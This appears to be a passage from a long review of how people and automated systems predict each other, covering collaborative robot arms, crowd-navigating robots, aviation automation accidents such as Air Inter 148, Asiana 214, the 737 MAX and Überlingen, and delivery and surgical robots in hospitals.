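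Lopez and colleagues tested how a robot should behave after predicting that a person's hand will be in its way. Their 111 participants, non-experts with an average age of 25, each encountered four versions of the pick-and-place arm. It either sped up or slowed down to avoid them, and it started to do so either early or late. Neither the change in speed nor the timing significantly affected the workload that participants reported, which was fairly low throughout. But they rated the arm as more hesitant when it slowed down (about 2.5 on a four-point scale) than when it sped up (2.2). They also rated it as weaker, rougher and more fragile when it slowed down.

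Making factory robots speed up near people on this evidence would be a mistake, because the differences are small and a faster arm needs a larger protective separation distance. Every version used forecasts, so the study can't show whether forecasting helped.

Reflexive movements are harder to predict than deliberate ones such as reaching. Di Vincenzo, Digo and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Narrative Review of Abrupt Movements in Human–Robot Interaction*, define abrupt movements as sudden, unexpected changes in action, path or intent. Fatigue or surprise may cause them in a person, and a fault or a change of task may cause them in a robot. The search found 56 papers, but the reviewers excluded 24, including several on neural-network forecasters, because the movements in them were fast but continuous and expected. Thirteen of the remaining 32 papers dealt with industrial arms. One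 used motion sensors to identify workers' abrupt movements, and another measured people's stress while a robot handed them things.

Detecting an abrupt action is more realistic than forecasting it, and may be enough to make the arm slow down. But the arm's response needs care because, as Di Vincenzo and colleagues point out, one party's action can provoke an abrupt response in the other. A worker who flinches may cause the arm to swerve, which may make the worker flinch again.

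### Freezing in a crowd

The same kind of feedback can stop a robot from moving at all. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the "freezing robot" problem, in which the surroundings become so complex that the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe.

Suppose a robot's software can predict each person's position to within half a metre one second ahead, and to within a metre two seconds ahead. The area each person might occupy grows from 0.8 to 3.1 m² over that extra second. In a crowd with one person per square metre, these areas soon overlap and leave hardly any gaps. More accurate forecasts would help, but a dense crowd may still have no open path until someone moves. People get through because others step aside for them, and a robot that treats everyone as a moving obstacle doesn't account for this.

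Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, therefore forecast the paths of the people and the robot together. They start with a separate forecast for each, then multiply the probability of every combination of paths by a factor for each pair at each moment:

1 − α exp(−d / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h controls the safety margin, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. If they are far apart, the factor is close to 1 and has almost no effect. If they would be in the same place, it falls to 1 − α, which makes that combination less likely. Combinations in which both give way a little remain likely. The robot picks the most probable combination and follows its own part of it, so it predicts the crowd and plans its own movement in the same step.

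The researchers tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where a wheeled robot had to travel 6 m among whoever was there. They completed 488 runs over about three months. An operator stopped the robot and the run counted as unsafe if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision.

| How the robot forecast people | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
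| Each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Together, expecting cooperation | 89 | 28% |
| Together, with knowledge of where people tend to go | 108 | 19% |

The first robot also knew where people tended to go, so knowledge of their destinations can't explain the gap. Expecting cooperation mattered more. A robot that didn't expect people to cooperate tended to creep along the walls, where it couldn't steer precisely enough. A simpler robot that moved straight ahead and slowed for people was safe by design, but it made no progress above 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8, even the cooperative planners consistently failed.

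An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout and probably influenced the crowd, though this applied to every version. People also had to notice the robot before they could cooperate with it. It was originally a camera and a laptop on a low base, which diners could hardly see in a crowd, so the researchers built it up to roughly the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat.

### The sidestepping problem

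Expecting cooperation doesn't help a robot if the person chooses not to cooperate. In one cafeteria run, a diner stood inspecting the robot, which stopped and turned on the spot to look for a clear path. The diner realised what it was doing and moved around with it, always staying in front. Trautman and colleagues called this the "robot dance".

People and robots can get into a similar stand-off by accident. Suppose a person and a robot meet head-on in a hallway and both move towards the window side. Each then forecasts that the other will stay there, so both move to the wall side. If they react equally fast and follow the same rule, they can go on like this indefinitely, even though each forecast was reasonable when it was made. Better sensors wouldn't help. One of them has to wait or commit to a side, and in the 2026 hallway experiments people walked more smoothly when the robot committed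 early.

When a robot arm and a worker both reach for the last bracket, the robot has to choose whether to give way. If it always does, the worker learns that reaching makes it retreat, and may start reaching in earlier. If it never does, the worker has to do all the adapting. A fixed rule about who goes first may work better than a good forecast of what the worker will do, since both the robot and the worker can learn the rule.

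### Swapping roles in training

A person and a robot can also work out their habits before the job starts. Human teams often do this through cross-training, in which members swap roles. In *Human-robot cross-training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) adapted this method for a person and a robot learning a shared plan.

At the gearbox bench, the worker would first fit bolts while the arm turned the housing. Then the worker would turn the housing while the arm acted out the bolt-fitting. This swap would show the arm's software how the worker likes the housing to be turned, and show the worker what the arm expects a bolt-fitter to do. According to *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training*, a later account of the method, the robot's model contains both its own sequence of actions and its expectations of what the person will prefer to do.

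In experiments with 36 people, Nikolaidis and Shah compared cross-training with standard reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. Cross-training led to significantly better team performance, and people trusted the robot more and thought it performed better. This makes sense, because the robot can learn from a reward whether it did well, but the person learns little about what the robot will do next.

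### A robot that tries to change the person's mind

Sometimes a worker's habit is worse than the alternative, and a robot that simply learns it will make the team perform worse. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, let the robot follow a different strategy from the worker's. Their model assumes that people consider only a limited stretch of recent history when they decide whether to keep their own strategy or adopt the robot's. Nikolaidis (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, defines a person's adaptability as the probability that they will switch to a strategy the robot has just shown them.

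Suppose a worker fits the near bolts first, although starting with the far ones would be quicker. An adaptable worker switches with probability 0.3 each time a robot arm demonstrates the better order, and a stubborn one with probability 0.05. After three demonstrations, 66% of adaptable workers and 14% of stubborn ones will have switched. If the two types are equally common, a worker who still hasn't switched has only a 29% chance of being adaptable. The arm could then reasonably stop demonstrating and work in the worker's order.

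In Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa's experiments, teams using this approach were more effective than teams whose robot only adapted to the person, and people kept their trust in the robot. Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) found similar results in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, where a person and a robot shared control of the robot's movement. When people were stubborn, the robot did what they wanted to keep their trust.

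The method relies on the robot being right about which strategy is better. A worker may start with the near bolts because the far ones are awkward to reach with a sore shoulder, and demonstrating the other order three times would then only annoy them. The robot should also resist only when it has a good reason, because for those few rounds it deliberately does something the worker doesn't expect.

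### Reading intent and showing it

Most experiments improve either the robot's forecast of the person or the person's forecast of the robot. Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues tried to improve both at once in *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration*. Eighteen students each picked up a cup from one side of a table while a robot took one from the other side. The robot then chose one of two bins to empty its cup into, and the student had to use the same bin.

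With intent recognition, the robot tracked a blue glove on the student's hand to work out which cup the student wanted before they grasped it. Without it, the robot waited until the student had taken a cup. The robot also moved to its bin either legibly or directly. Each student tried all four combinations.

Legible motion significantly raised ratings of the team's fluency and of the robot's contribution and capability. Recognising the student's intent did not significantly improve performance. The person and the robot moved at the same time most often when the robot had only one of the two features, either early recognition with direct motion or late recognition with legible motion. Even so, 14 of the 18 students thought one version was significantly better than the others, and seven of them chose the version with both features.

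The experiment was unlikely to show much benefit from recognition. The robot's movements took about a minute, so starting slightly earlier saved only a small share of the time. Many students also timed their pouring to match the robot's rather than trying to be quick. However, the researchers left out the rounds in which recognition failed, which would have shown the harm done by wrong or late guesses. The result is a reason to test the two features together, because the benefit of one may shrink or disappear when a designer adds the other.

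### Does a robot that keeps adapting stay predictable?

A robot can adapt to people's goals without seeming erratic. Liu's participants rated the predictive robot as more trustworthy than the less adaptive ones, and their preference for it grew with experience. But that robot moved in straight lines between a few visible jobs, so its changes of plan were easy to follow. Neither Liu nor Lopez asked participants to predict what the robot would do next, so a robot that people liked may still have been hard to predict.

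An arm that recalculates its path many times a second is a harder case. Grushko, Vysocký and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Mutual Understanding for Human-Robot Collaboration*, warn that workers can become anxious when a robot changes its path and approaches them, because they don't know what it plans to do. They combine human-aware planning with devices that communicate the planned path through touch. Dinh, Oguz and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptation and Transfer of Robot Motion Policies for Close Proximity Human-Robot Interaction*, try to make the avoiding movement itself predictable, and note that comfort may vary with the person and the task.

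Limiting when a robot adapts probably also helps. The gearbox arm could learn a worker's preferred order during training. Between cycles, it could change which part it fetches, but once it started to reach, it would keep to the same few paths. If a hand got in the way, the arm would slow down on its current path before trying a new one. This would save less time than constant replanning, but a worker who looked up while the arm was reaching would still know where it was going.

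## What did aviation learn from automation that crews could not follow?

Airline pilots worked with machines that changed their own behaviour decades before most factory workers did. From the 1980s, cockpit computers took over more of the flying, and pilots spent more time setting up and watching the computers. Investigators have since traced several fatal accidents, sometimes second by second, to people who didn't know what an automated system was doing or what instructions it had given someone else. The best-supported remedy is a warning that the aircraft is close to the ground, which works whether or not the crew understand their autopilot.

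### One input, several meanings

A mode is an operating state that determines what a machine does with an input. An autopilot has modes such as holding an altitude, descending at a chosen rate and following a stored route. Mode confusion occurs when an operator is wrong about which mode an automated system is in, and so about what it will do.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a pilot selecting a lower altitude, which normally sets a new target. But on one airliner, if the aircraft was already within 200 feet of its old target, the same action started an "open descent". The engines went to idle, and the autopilot held the chosen speed by descending steeply, ignoring any altitude limits the crew had programmed. This contributed to a 1990 crash at Bangalore, in which the crew realised what had happened only ten seconds before impact.

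Modes can also change without any pilot input. The autopilot may switch modes when the aircraft reaches its target altitude or is about to fly too fast or too slowly. The change appears as a few letters on a display, and the pilot has to notice them and remember what they mean.

### What pilots could and couldn't predict

Earl Wiener, who surveyed Boeing 757 pilots in the 1980s, said that crews most often asked what their automation was doing, why it had done that, and what it would do next. Sarter and Woods added another question, how the crew had ever got into the mode they were in.

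Of the 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline who were sent a questionnaire, 135 replied. Among those with less than 1,200 hours on the aircraft, 79% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them. Of all respondents, 45% agreed that it had modes and features they still didn't understand. Pilots with a surprise to report may have been more likely to answer, so these percentages could be too high, but the incidents they described are still informative.

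In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew didn't enter the new cruising altitude in the flight computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. The pilots eventually worked out why and started the descent themselves. The computer then commanded a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path.

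The largest group of reports, 63, concerned the modes that control climbs and descents, as in this case. Another 54 were about the computer rejecting what pilots typed. The airline used three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats for the same entry, so a pilot who had learned one version well could be wrong about the next aircraft.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews in training, then tested 20 pilots one at a time on an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service, and six were finishing their training on it.

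| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Change a route, set up a holding pattern and do similar routine jobs | Fewer than 6 of the 20 had difficulty |
| Describe how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 4 disconnected the automatic throttle without prompting |
| Say which key mode indications would appear during take-off | 5 named both |
| Say how to leave the approach mode late in the descent | 3 knew all three ways and 7 knew none |

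The abandoned take-off is the most worrying of these. Below 64 knots, the throttles will move forward again if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting the automatic throttle. One of the four who gave the right answer did so only because it was standard procedure, and did not know the reason.

In the simulator, some displays also made changes easy to miss. When the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway failed, the relevant symbols disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

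A sample of twenty pilots on one type of aircraft can't show how common these gaps were across the industry, and describing a procedure is different from carrying it out. But the method was good, because it tested people's predictions during a task, and did so more thoroughly than most studies of factory robots have. The results also explain why the gaps could last for years. Pilots can manage ordinary flights with a few familiar modes and may never have to abandon a take-off at 40 knots.

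### "-3.3" and "-33"

On the night of 20 January 1992, Air Inter flight 148, an Airbus A320, hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, the captain had briefed a descent at 3.3 degrees. The aircraft instead descended at 3,300 feet per minute.

Pilots used the same knob to set the angle and the rate, and pressed a button to switch between them. The window above it displayed "-3.3" for the angle and "-33" for the rate, with the name of the mode beside the number. The two commands produce very different flight paths:

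rate of descent = ground speed × tan(angle)

At 140 knots, or about 14,200 feet per minute over the ground, an aircraft descending at an angle of 3.3 degrees loses roughly 820 feet per minute. Descending at 3,300 feet per minute at that speed requires an angle of about 13 degrees. The aircraft began its descent at 5,000 feet and hit the mountain at 2,620 feet, a drop that takes only 43 seconds at 3,300 feet per minute.

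The French investigators thought the crew had quite probably mixed up the modes, but couldn't prove it. They thought a fault in the control panel was very improbable. The crew had left out several required callouts and were concentrating on lining up with the runway. About 30 seconds into the descent, the captain said they needed to watch it, while the first officer was commenting on their lateral position.

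The captain had flown only 162 hours on the A320, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). Seven weeks before the accident, another A320 under his command had unexpectedly steepened its descent to 5,000 feet per minute, and he had overridden the autopilot to level off. The airline and the manufacturer investigated but couldn't explain the descent, so he had little to help him predict another surprise.

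The displays showed every fact that the crew needed, but the Commission of Investigation, in its *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), objected to how they showed it. Small letters and digits indicated the modes, so a pilot had to look directly at them and decode them, and a quick glance could mislead the crew. The navigation screen also had a detailed map of the aircraft's horizontal position but no picture of its descent path or of the high ground ahead. That may have encouraged the crew to attend to their horizontal position and neglect their descent and the terrain.

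### A throttle that stopped controlling speed

On 6 July 2013, Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall short of the runway in San Francisco, and three passengers died. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US accident investigation board (NTSB), reports that the crew were too high on approach in clear weather. The pilot selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster, but the altitude set on the panel was above the aircraft, so the plane started to climb.

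The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles to idle. This put the automatic throttle into a mode called "hold", in which it no longer controlled airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. At 500 feet, the aircraft was at the right speed but still slowing, with its engines at idle. It was descending at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. The crew recognised the danger at about 200 feet but didn't try to climb away until the aircraft was below 100 feet, when it could no longer do so.

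The pilot at Strasbourg probably misread a mode he had set himself. The Asiana pilot moved the throttles for another reason and changed a mode without knowing it. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report AAR 14 01* (2014) found that he misunderstood how the autopilot and the automatic throttle worked together in this mode. The report called for a simpler design as well as better training.

Asiana argued that the crew had reasonably expected the automatic throttle to keep the aircraft fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that American and European regulators had already warned Boeing about this behaviour. The board still mostly blamed the crew, who mismanaged the descent, failed to monitor their speed and abandoned the landing too late, but it listed the system's complexity and Boeing's inadequate documentation as contributing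 factors. Both views seem right. The crew had an airspeed display throughout, but they probably neglected it because they believed the automatic throttle was controlling the speed.

### A function missing from the manual

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training, so the crew of Lion Air flight 610 couldn't have looked up what their aircraft was doing.

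On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS soon after the aircraft left Jakarta. Each activation could move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. Pilots could stop it with a switch on the control column, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they let go. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's investigators concluded that the lack of guidance on MCAS made it harder for the crew to respond properly.

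The evening before, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. They cut power to the stabiliser motor and finished the flight. So a crew could survive the fault without knowing about MCAS, but only if they recognised the pattern among several alarms and picked the right checklist.

Disclosure alone did not prevent the second crash. Airlines had received instructions for dealing with the fault by the time Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019. The crew switched off the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the stabiliser by hand. They turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

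Boeing then revised MCAS so that it compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree, activates only once for each high reading, and can't push the nose down further than pilots can overcome by pulling on the column. Regulators also required simulator training. The new limits probably matter more than pilots' new knowledge of the system, because the limits still protect a crew that doesn't work out in time what is happening.

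### The controller at Überlingen

An automated system can also leave two people with opposite ideas of what is about to happen. On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 airliner collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft get dangerously close, their TCAS units issue coordinated advice for one crew to climb and the other to descend.

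The times below, in UTC, come from the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigators.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews hear a TCAS traffic warning |
| 21:34:49 | The controller in Zurich starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises the Boeing crew to descend and the Tupolev crew to climb |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
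| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear them |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide |

The controller didn't know that TCAS had advised either crew. He saw the Tupolev start to descend, thought he had solved the problem, and turned to another aircraft on a second screen. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that the system was saying "climb". The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew apparently didn't consider that the other aircraft was almost certainly receiving the opposite advice.

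Their manuals gave them conflicting guidance. One passage prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice, while another gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. The controller was also poorly placed to help. He was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, his main telephone lines were out of service, and maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert on his radar.

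The BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS advice even when a controller contradicts it, and international rules now require this. The rule makes the crews predictable to each other. A pilot who gets TCAS advice to climb can expect the other pilot to descend, without hearing from the controller or knowing anything about the other crew.

It also recommended sending the advice automatically to controllers' screens. At Überlingen, the radio report came 23 seconds after the advice. An instant display would have shown the advice seven seconds before the controller repeated his order, though waiting for the next radar update could have taken up most of that time. The display might have stopped him from repeating the order, but it would have helped less once he had turned to the other screen.

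Tests of such displays have given mixed results. In 2003, EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, tried one with 30 controllers from ten centres, and most saw clear benefits (*RADE-1 Experimental Report*, 2009). In a later simulation, RADE-2A, controllers gave instructions that contradicted TCAS only when they had no display of its advice. EUROCONTROL found no sign that the display distracted them from other traffic. A further experiment, around airports, did not give a fair comparison because the runs with the display happened to include more encounters caused by pilot or controller error, which EUROCONTROL acknowledged involve more work and confusion with or without the display.

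The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014) reported that simulations in Germany had shown that displaying the advisories to controllers was feasible, but were inconclusive on safety. Licu's *Why Display TCAS Resolution Advisories at Controller Working Positions* (2015) concluded that no study had demonstrated convincing benefits. That may be too harsh on RADE-2A, which measured the error made at Überlingen. But once pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it, a contradictory order does less harm, so the display can prevent less harm.

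### Which remedies have worked?

The best figures are for ground-proximity warnings, which sound when an aircraft is about to hit terrain. The FAA reports that in the five years before the equipment became compulsory in 1975, the United States averaged 2.8 crashes a year in which an airworthy airliner flew into the ground. There was one such crash in 1978 and then none until 1985. The drop is large, though other improvements may have contributed. In confidential reports from 1983 to 1991, crews also credited the warnings with preventing at least 35 accidents.

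The Air Inter A320 had no such system. French tests in the 1970s had produced so many false alarms that the government declined to require it, and the airline chose not to fit it. Objecting to the false alarms was reasonable at the time, since crews learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. Manufacturers later improved the equipment, and the airline had started to buy it for its A320s but hadn't yet installed any. The warning protects people who have misunderstood the machine, as does the protective separation distance around a robot arm.

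There is less evidence for clearer displays. After the Strasbourg crash, the A320's panel showed a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300", which is hard to mistake for an angle of 3.3 degrees. This is an obvious improvement, but it prevents confusion between only two of the many modes. The Commission of Investigation also wanted regulators to make manufacturers test new cockpit designs in experiments that account for likely human error.

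Training helps with situations that pilots meet often. In the simulator study, five of the six pilots still in training forgot at least once to activate a mode after entering a new target, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. All six trainees failed to predict what would happen if they demanded too steep a climb, compared with only five of the experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods thought the courses taught too many recipes and not enough about how the system worked as a whole. They recommended continuing the training after pilots started flying the aircraft, including practice in situations too rare or dangerous to try with passengers on board.

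Written procedures may help too. Bhana (2010), in *By the Book*, argued from a survey at one American airline that good written guidance makes pilots less complacent when supervising automation. The survey covered 4.5% of the airline's pilots and relied on self-reports, so it is weak evidence that guidance changes behaviour. Procedures also fail when crews skip them, as the Air Inter and Asiana crews did.

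None of this has ended the surprises. In EUROCONTROL's safety magazine *HindSight*, Barshi traces research on them from Wiener's work in 1989 to a 2024 paper, and writes that people still struggle with the role of supervisor. This may be partly because each new function gives crews something else to track. After the Asiana crash, the accident board's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that designers trying to compensate for unreliable humans had unwittingly created new and sometimes more serious kinds of error, according to WGBH's *NTSB* (2014).

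### Robots around the aircraft

Aviation also uses physical robots on the ground, where mechanics and baggage handlers need to predict what they will do. Boeing spent about six years on robots that worked in pairs, one inside the 777's fuselage and one outside, to fasten its sections together. In 2019 it replaced them with simpler machines that drill the holes while mechanics fit the fasteners by hand. Many mechanics had been finishing work the robots left undone. For those mechanics, predicting which fasteners would be missing was more useful than predicting where a robot's arm would move next.

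Airports have begun to use driverless tractors to pull baggage carts, and these tractors have modes, as an autopilot does. A stationary tractor might be switched off for loading, or it might be waiting for a person to clear its path and will move off as soon as they do. A handler who thinks a waiting tractor is switched off could step between the carts just before they move. Two lights of different colours would help only those who remembered the code, as with the A320's small letters. It would be safer if opening a cart to load it also locked the brakes, so that the handler didn't have to know the mode.

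## What happens when robots share hospital corridors and operating rooms?

A hospital can't train its patients and visitors to share a corridor with a delivery robot, the way an airport can train everyone who works near its driverless tractors. Many of them encounter the robot only once, while ill or worried. Staff, who usually didn't choose the robot, have to work around it every day, and fieldwork suggests that they accept it when its deliveries fit their ward's routine. Surgical robots copy a surgeon's movements instead of planning their own, but they create a different problem by hiding the surgeon from the rest of the team.

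Laboratory hallway studies have tested how a robot can signal which side it will pass on, but hospitals also have elevators, where nobody can step aside. *The Robot Versus the Sign* (van den Heuvel, 2009) quotes a story about the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who once shared an elevator at Stanford Hospital with a robot the size of a washing machine that delivered X-ray films. When the door closed, the robot spun 180 degrees so that it could drive out forwards, and nearly knocked him down. A machine 60 cm square needs a circle 85 cm across to turn on the spot, so its corners would hit anyone standing 10 cm from its side. Boing Boing (2009) ran the story under the text of a sign that warned people not to board the elevator with the robot. A rule like that protects people who read the sign, even if they don't know why the robot turns.

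### One robot on two kinds of ward

*Robots in Organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) is an ethnographic study of a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. Staff on the post-partum units made the robot part of their routine, but on the medical units it disrupted work and staff resisted it.

The robot was a TUG, a box on wheels made by Aethon that travels through corridors and elevators and plays a spoken message when it arrives. Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?* quotes some of the staff. One person on the post-natal ward called it "my buddy". On the cancer ward, some staff kicked it. A member of the nursing staff there told it to shut up because she was on the phone, and threatened to kick it in the camera if it announced itself again.

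Mutlu and Forlizzi trace the difference to the patients, who shaped everything else about the work. Medical staff had little tolerance for interruptions. They thought the robot took more effort than it saved, and it kept breaking down in busy, cluttered corridors. Boinot explains in *A robot as a co-worker?* that emergencies were rarer on the post-natal ward and staff had fewer things to do at once. One support worker there didn't have to move patients, so she or he was always available to load linen onto the robot.

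The cancer ward's complaints came from the robot's inability to predict people. It couldn't tell whether the nurse on the phone was free to deal with a delivery, or whether a patient was coming the other way. One member of staff found it insulting to stand aside for patients while the robot "just barrels right on". The robot already behaved the same way every time, and the nurse could recite its message, so more legible motion would have done little about either complaint. It might have helped if the robot had held its message until the nurse had put down the phone, or had sent a silent notice to whoever had ordered the delivery.

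This evidence comes from one hospital, and it shows more about whether people accepted the robot than about how accurately they predicted its behaviour. But the comparison is strong because both wards used the same machine with the same program. Factory interviews had found that people's beliefs about a robot vary with their jobs. On these wards, people's jobs also determined whether the same behaviour was a help or a nuisance.

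In 2011, Ljungblad, Kotrbova and colleagues brought a robot called RobCab to a small Swedish hospital to carry blood samples. In *Hospital robot at work* (2012), they asked whether staff see such a robot as alien or as an intelligent colleague. According to Scienceline's *Artificial emotional intelligence* (2013), the nurses met RobCab during a coffee break, and its first delivery was a box of chocolates. Ljungblad recalled that the nurses still didn't appreciate having it there at first.

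### The robot that needed a handler

Moxi, a newer delivery robot, has an arm that can hold a badge to a door reader and digital eyes that turn into pink hearts. Seattle Met (2023) describes patients and visitors watching, slightly confused, as it stops in a hallway to open a door. MultiCare, a hospital group in Washington State, introduced Moxi in 2023 and had 14 of the robots at the peak.

Nurses criticized the robot Moxi in *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, a 2026 Proof News investigation. At Good Samaritan Hospital, Moxi got lost in the corridors, went back and forth in front of the elevators, and spun in circles if something blocked its charging spot. Eventually a person had to walk around with it. Good Samaritan stopped using Moxi in July 2024. Tacoma General stopped in August 2025, when management told staff that they hadn't used the robots much.

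The nurses had stopped giving Moxi blood samples because they worried that the samples would reach the laboratory too late. If a robot gets lost with one sample in ten, a nurse who sends ten samples has a 65% chance of having to redraw blood from at least one patient. In intensive care, it makes sense to prefer a slower method with a known arrival time. One Good Samaritan nurse said that staff used Moxi most often to send candy to other floors, a task in which delays harm no one.

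Moxi's maker, Diligent Robotics, reports more than 1.3 million completed tasks and nearly 100 robots, but those figures don't show how often a person had to help. The company says the early work at MultiCare helped it improve how the robot uses elevators. Proof News asked 14 hospitals that had deployed Moxi whether they still used it; five said yes, and the rest didn't reply. Stephanie Jesso, an engineering researcher, found 19 people on Reddit who described direct experience of Moxi, all of it negative, though people with a grievance are more likely to post. MultiCare's nurses were also in a dispute over staffing and breaks, and some resented the money spent on robots. The reporting is therefore good evidence of how Moxi failed in these buildings, but weaker evidence about the robot in general. Ross Koppel, who studies medical computing, said many hospitals consist of separate buildings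 joined by long hallways, elevators and stairs, which are harder for a robot to navigate.

Warmbein and Sehn (2025) report a more systematic trial on a nuclear medicine ward in Munich. Over seven months, 16 nurses and two service assistants worked alongside JEEVES, a robot with four refrigerated drawers that its makers had designed as a hotel minibar. Patients used a phone app to order water, towels, cool packs or toothbrushes directly from the robot. The app sent other requests to the right member of staff.

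The researchers followed one nurse at a time through six shifts in each observation period, recorded every walk, and collected 172 questionnaires. They found that the robot had no direct effect on stress or how far the nurses walked. About two-thirds of the 3,444 recorded walks were shorter than 10 metres, and a robot that carries drinks along a corridor can't replace many of those. The share of long walks fell late in the trial, but the study had no comparison ward, so something other than the robot could have caused the drop.

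This ward was about as favourable a setting as a hospital can offer. Doctors planned the treatments in advance, patients stayed isolated in their rooms for 48 hours, and there were few visitors or emergencies. Even so, fire doors confined the robot to one corridor, and until the last month its operators supervised it on the ward whenever it ran. The trial shows that a ward can accommodate a delivery robot, but it provides little evidence of how well the robot would work among visitors and hurried staff.

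### Whose errand is it, and who may stop it?

A nurse who sees a delivery robot leave an elevator may be able to tell from its movement which way it will turn, but not whose order it is carrying, whether somebody on the ward has to unload it, or how long it will stand in the doorway. Studies of robot motion rarely deal with these questions because they usually give each participant one robot and one task. On a ward, the answers depend mostly on how the hospital organises the robot's work.

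Fixed routes and known destinations make a robot easier to predict. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services*, a 2026 study, describes a robot that takes infusions from a hospital pharmacy to the wards. Staff pack the bags by ward and enter the destination, and the robot follows a preprogrammed route that can serve four departments in one trip. A nurse who knows the order of the stops can estimate when the infusions will arrive before the robot is in sight. The robot's listed speed of 2.0 m/s is faster than the 1.6 m/s walking speed assumed in factory safety standards, so people who share its corridors would also benefit from knowing the route.

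A schedule helps less when work arrives unpredictably. According to *Robot, Uninterrupted*, a study of emergency departments, staff there may be interrupted as often as every six minutes. Staff can anticipate a robot that comes at ten every morning, but they can't know in advance whether the person who should unload it will be free. This is less of a problem if the person who needs an item orders it, because that person is already expecting the delivery. The Munich app worked this way for patients.

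People also need to know what they can do when a robot is in the way. A nurse told Proof News that a Moxi robot at Tacoma General had followed a colleague into an elevator and wedged her into a corner. The colleague had to ride to the robot's floor, wait for it to get out, and then go back down. Knowing the robot's destination would only have helped her estimate how long she would be stuck. She needed a way to make the robot back out, and a patient or visitor would need one that works without training.

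Nurses could often warn a hospital about such problems, since they know when the corridors fill up and who is free to unload a cart. David Keepnews, who leads the Washington State Nurses Association, said the union didn't oppose Moxi in principle but objected to MultiCare introducing technology without involving nurses, according to the Tacoma News Tribune's *Tacoma General's newest employee works 22 hours a day*. The union has its own interests, but the objection is also practical. Laurel Riek, who studies human-robot interaction, told Proof News that workers end up babysitting such machines, for example by charging them or freeing them when they get stuck. If the hospital hasn't assigned that work to anyone, a stuck robot can stay in the corridor until someone decides to deal with it.

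### Working with a surgeon across the room

In an operating room, the surgeon has the plan. With the da Vinci, the most studied surgical robot, the surgeon sits at a console by the wall, looks into a viewer and moves two hand controls. The robot's arms copy those movements inside the patient, while nurses and an assistant stay at the bedside. In open surgery, the surgeon and the team can see each other's hands and faces. During robotic surgery, the console blocks the surgeon's view of the team, and the machinery gets in the way of the team members' views of each other.

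For *Sensing (Co)operations* (2019), Cheatle, Pelikan and colleagues spent 14 months at two American teaching hospitals, where they observed 31 operations, 16 of them robotic, filmed 12, and interviewed surgeons, nurses, other staff and the manufacturer. They found that surgical teams lost some cues and gained others when they worked with a robot. Screens around the room show everyone the view from the camera inside the patient, so people at the bedside can watch the instruments closely and judge where they are going. During one operation, an assistant warned that a tool was getting close to the bladder, and a nurse called out too. The surgeon curtly dismissed the warnings and carried on.

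The team could anticipate the movement but could do little to stop it. A surgeon recalled another time when someone on the team tried to overrule his judgement. He treated it as a question of rank, but said that in hindsight the other person might have been right.

Sharing a picture can also make a team wrongly confident that everyone sees the same thing. In another operation, the surgeon complained that his image was blurred, but the screens around the room looked sharp. He had to send his own view to the screens before the team understood the problem. The assistant eventually found a kink in a gas tube.

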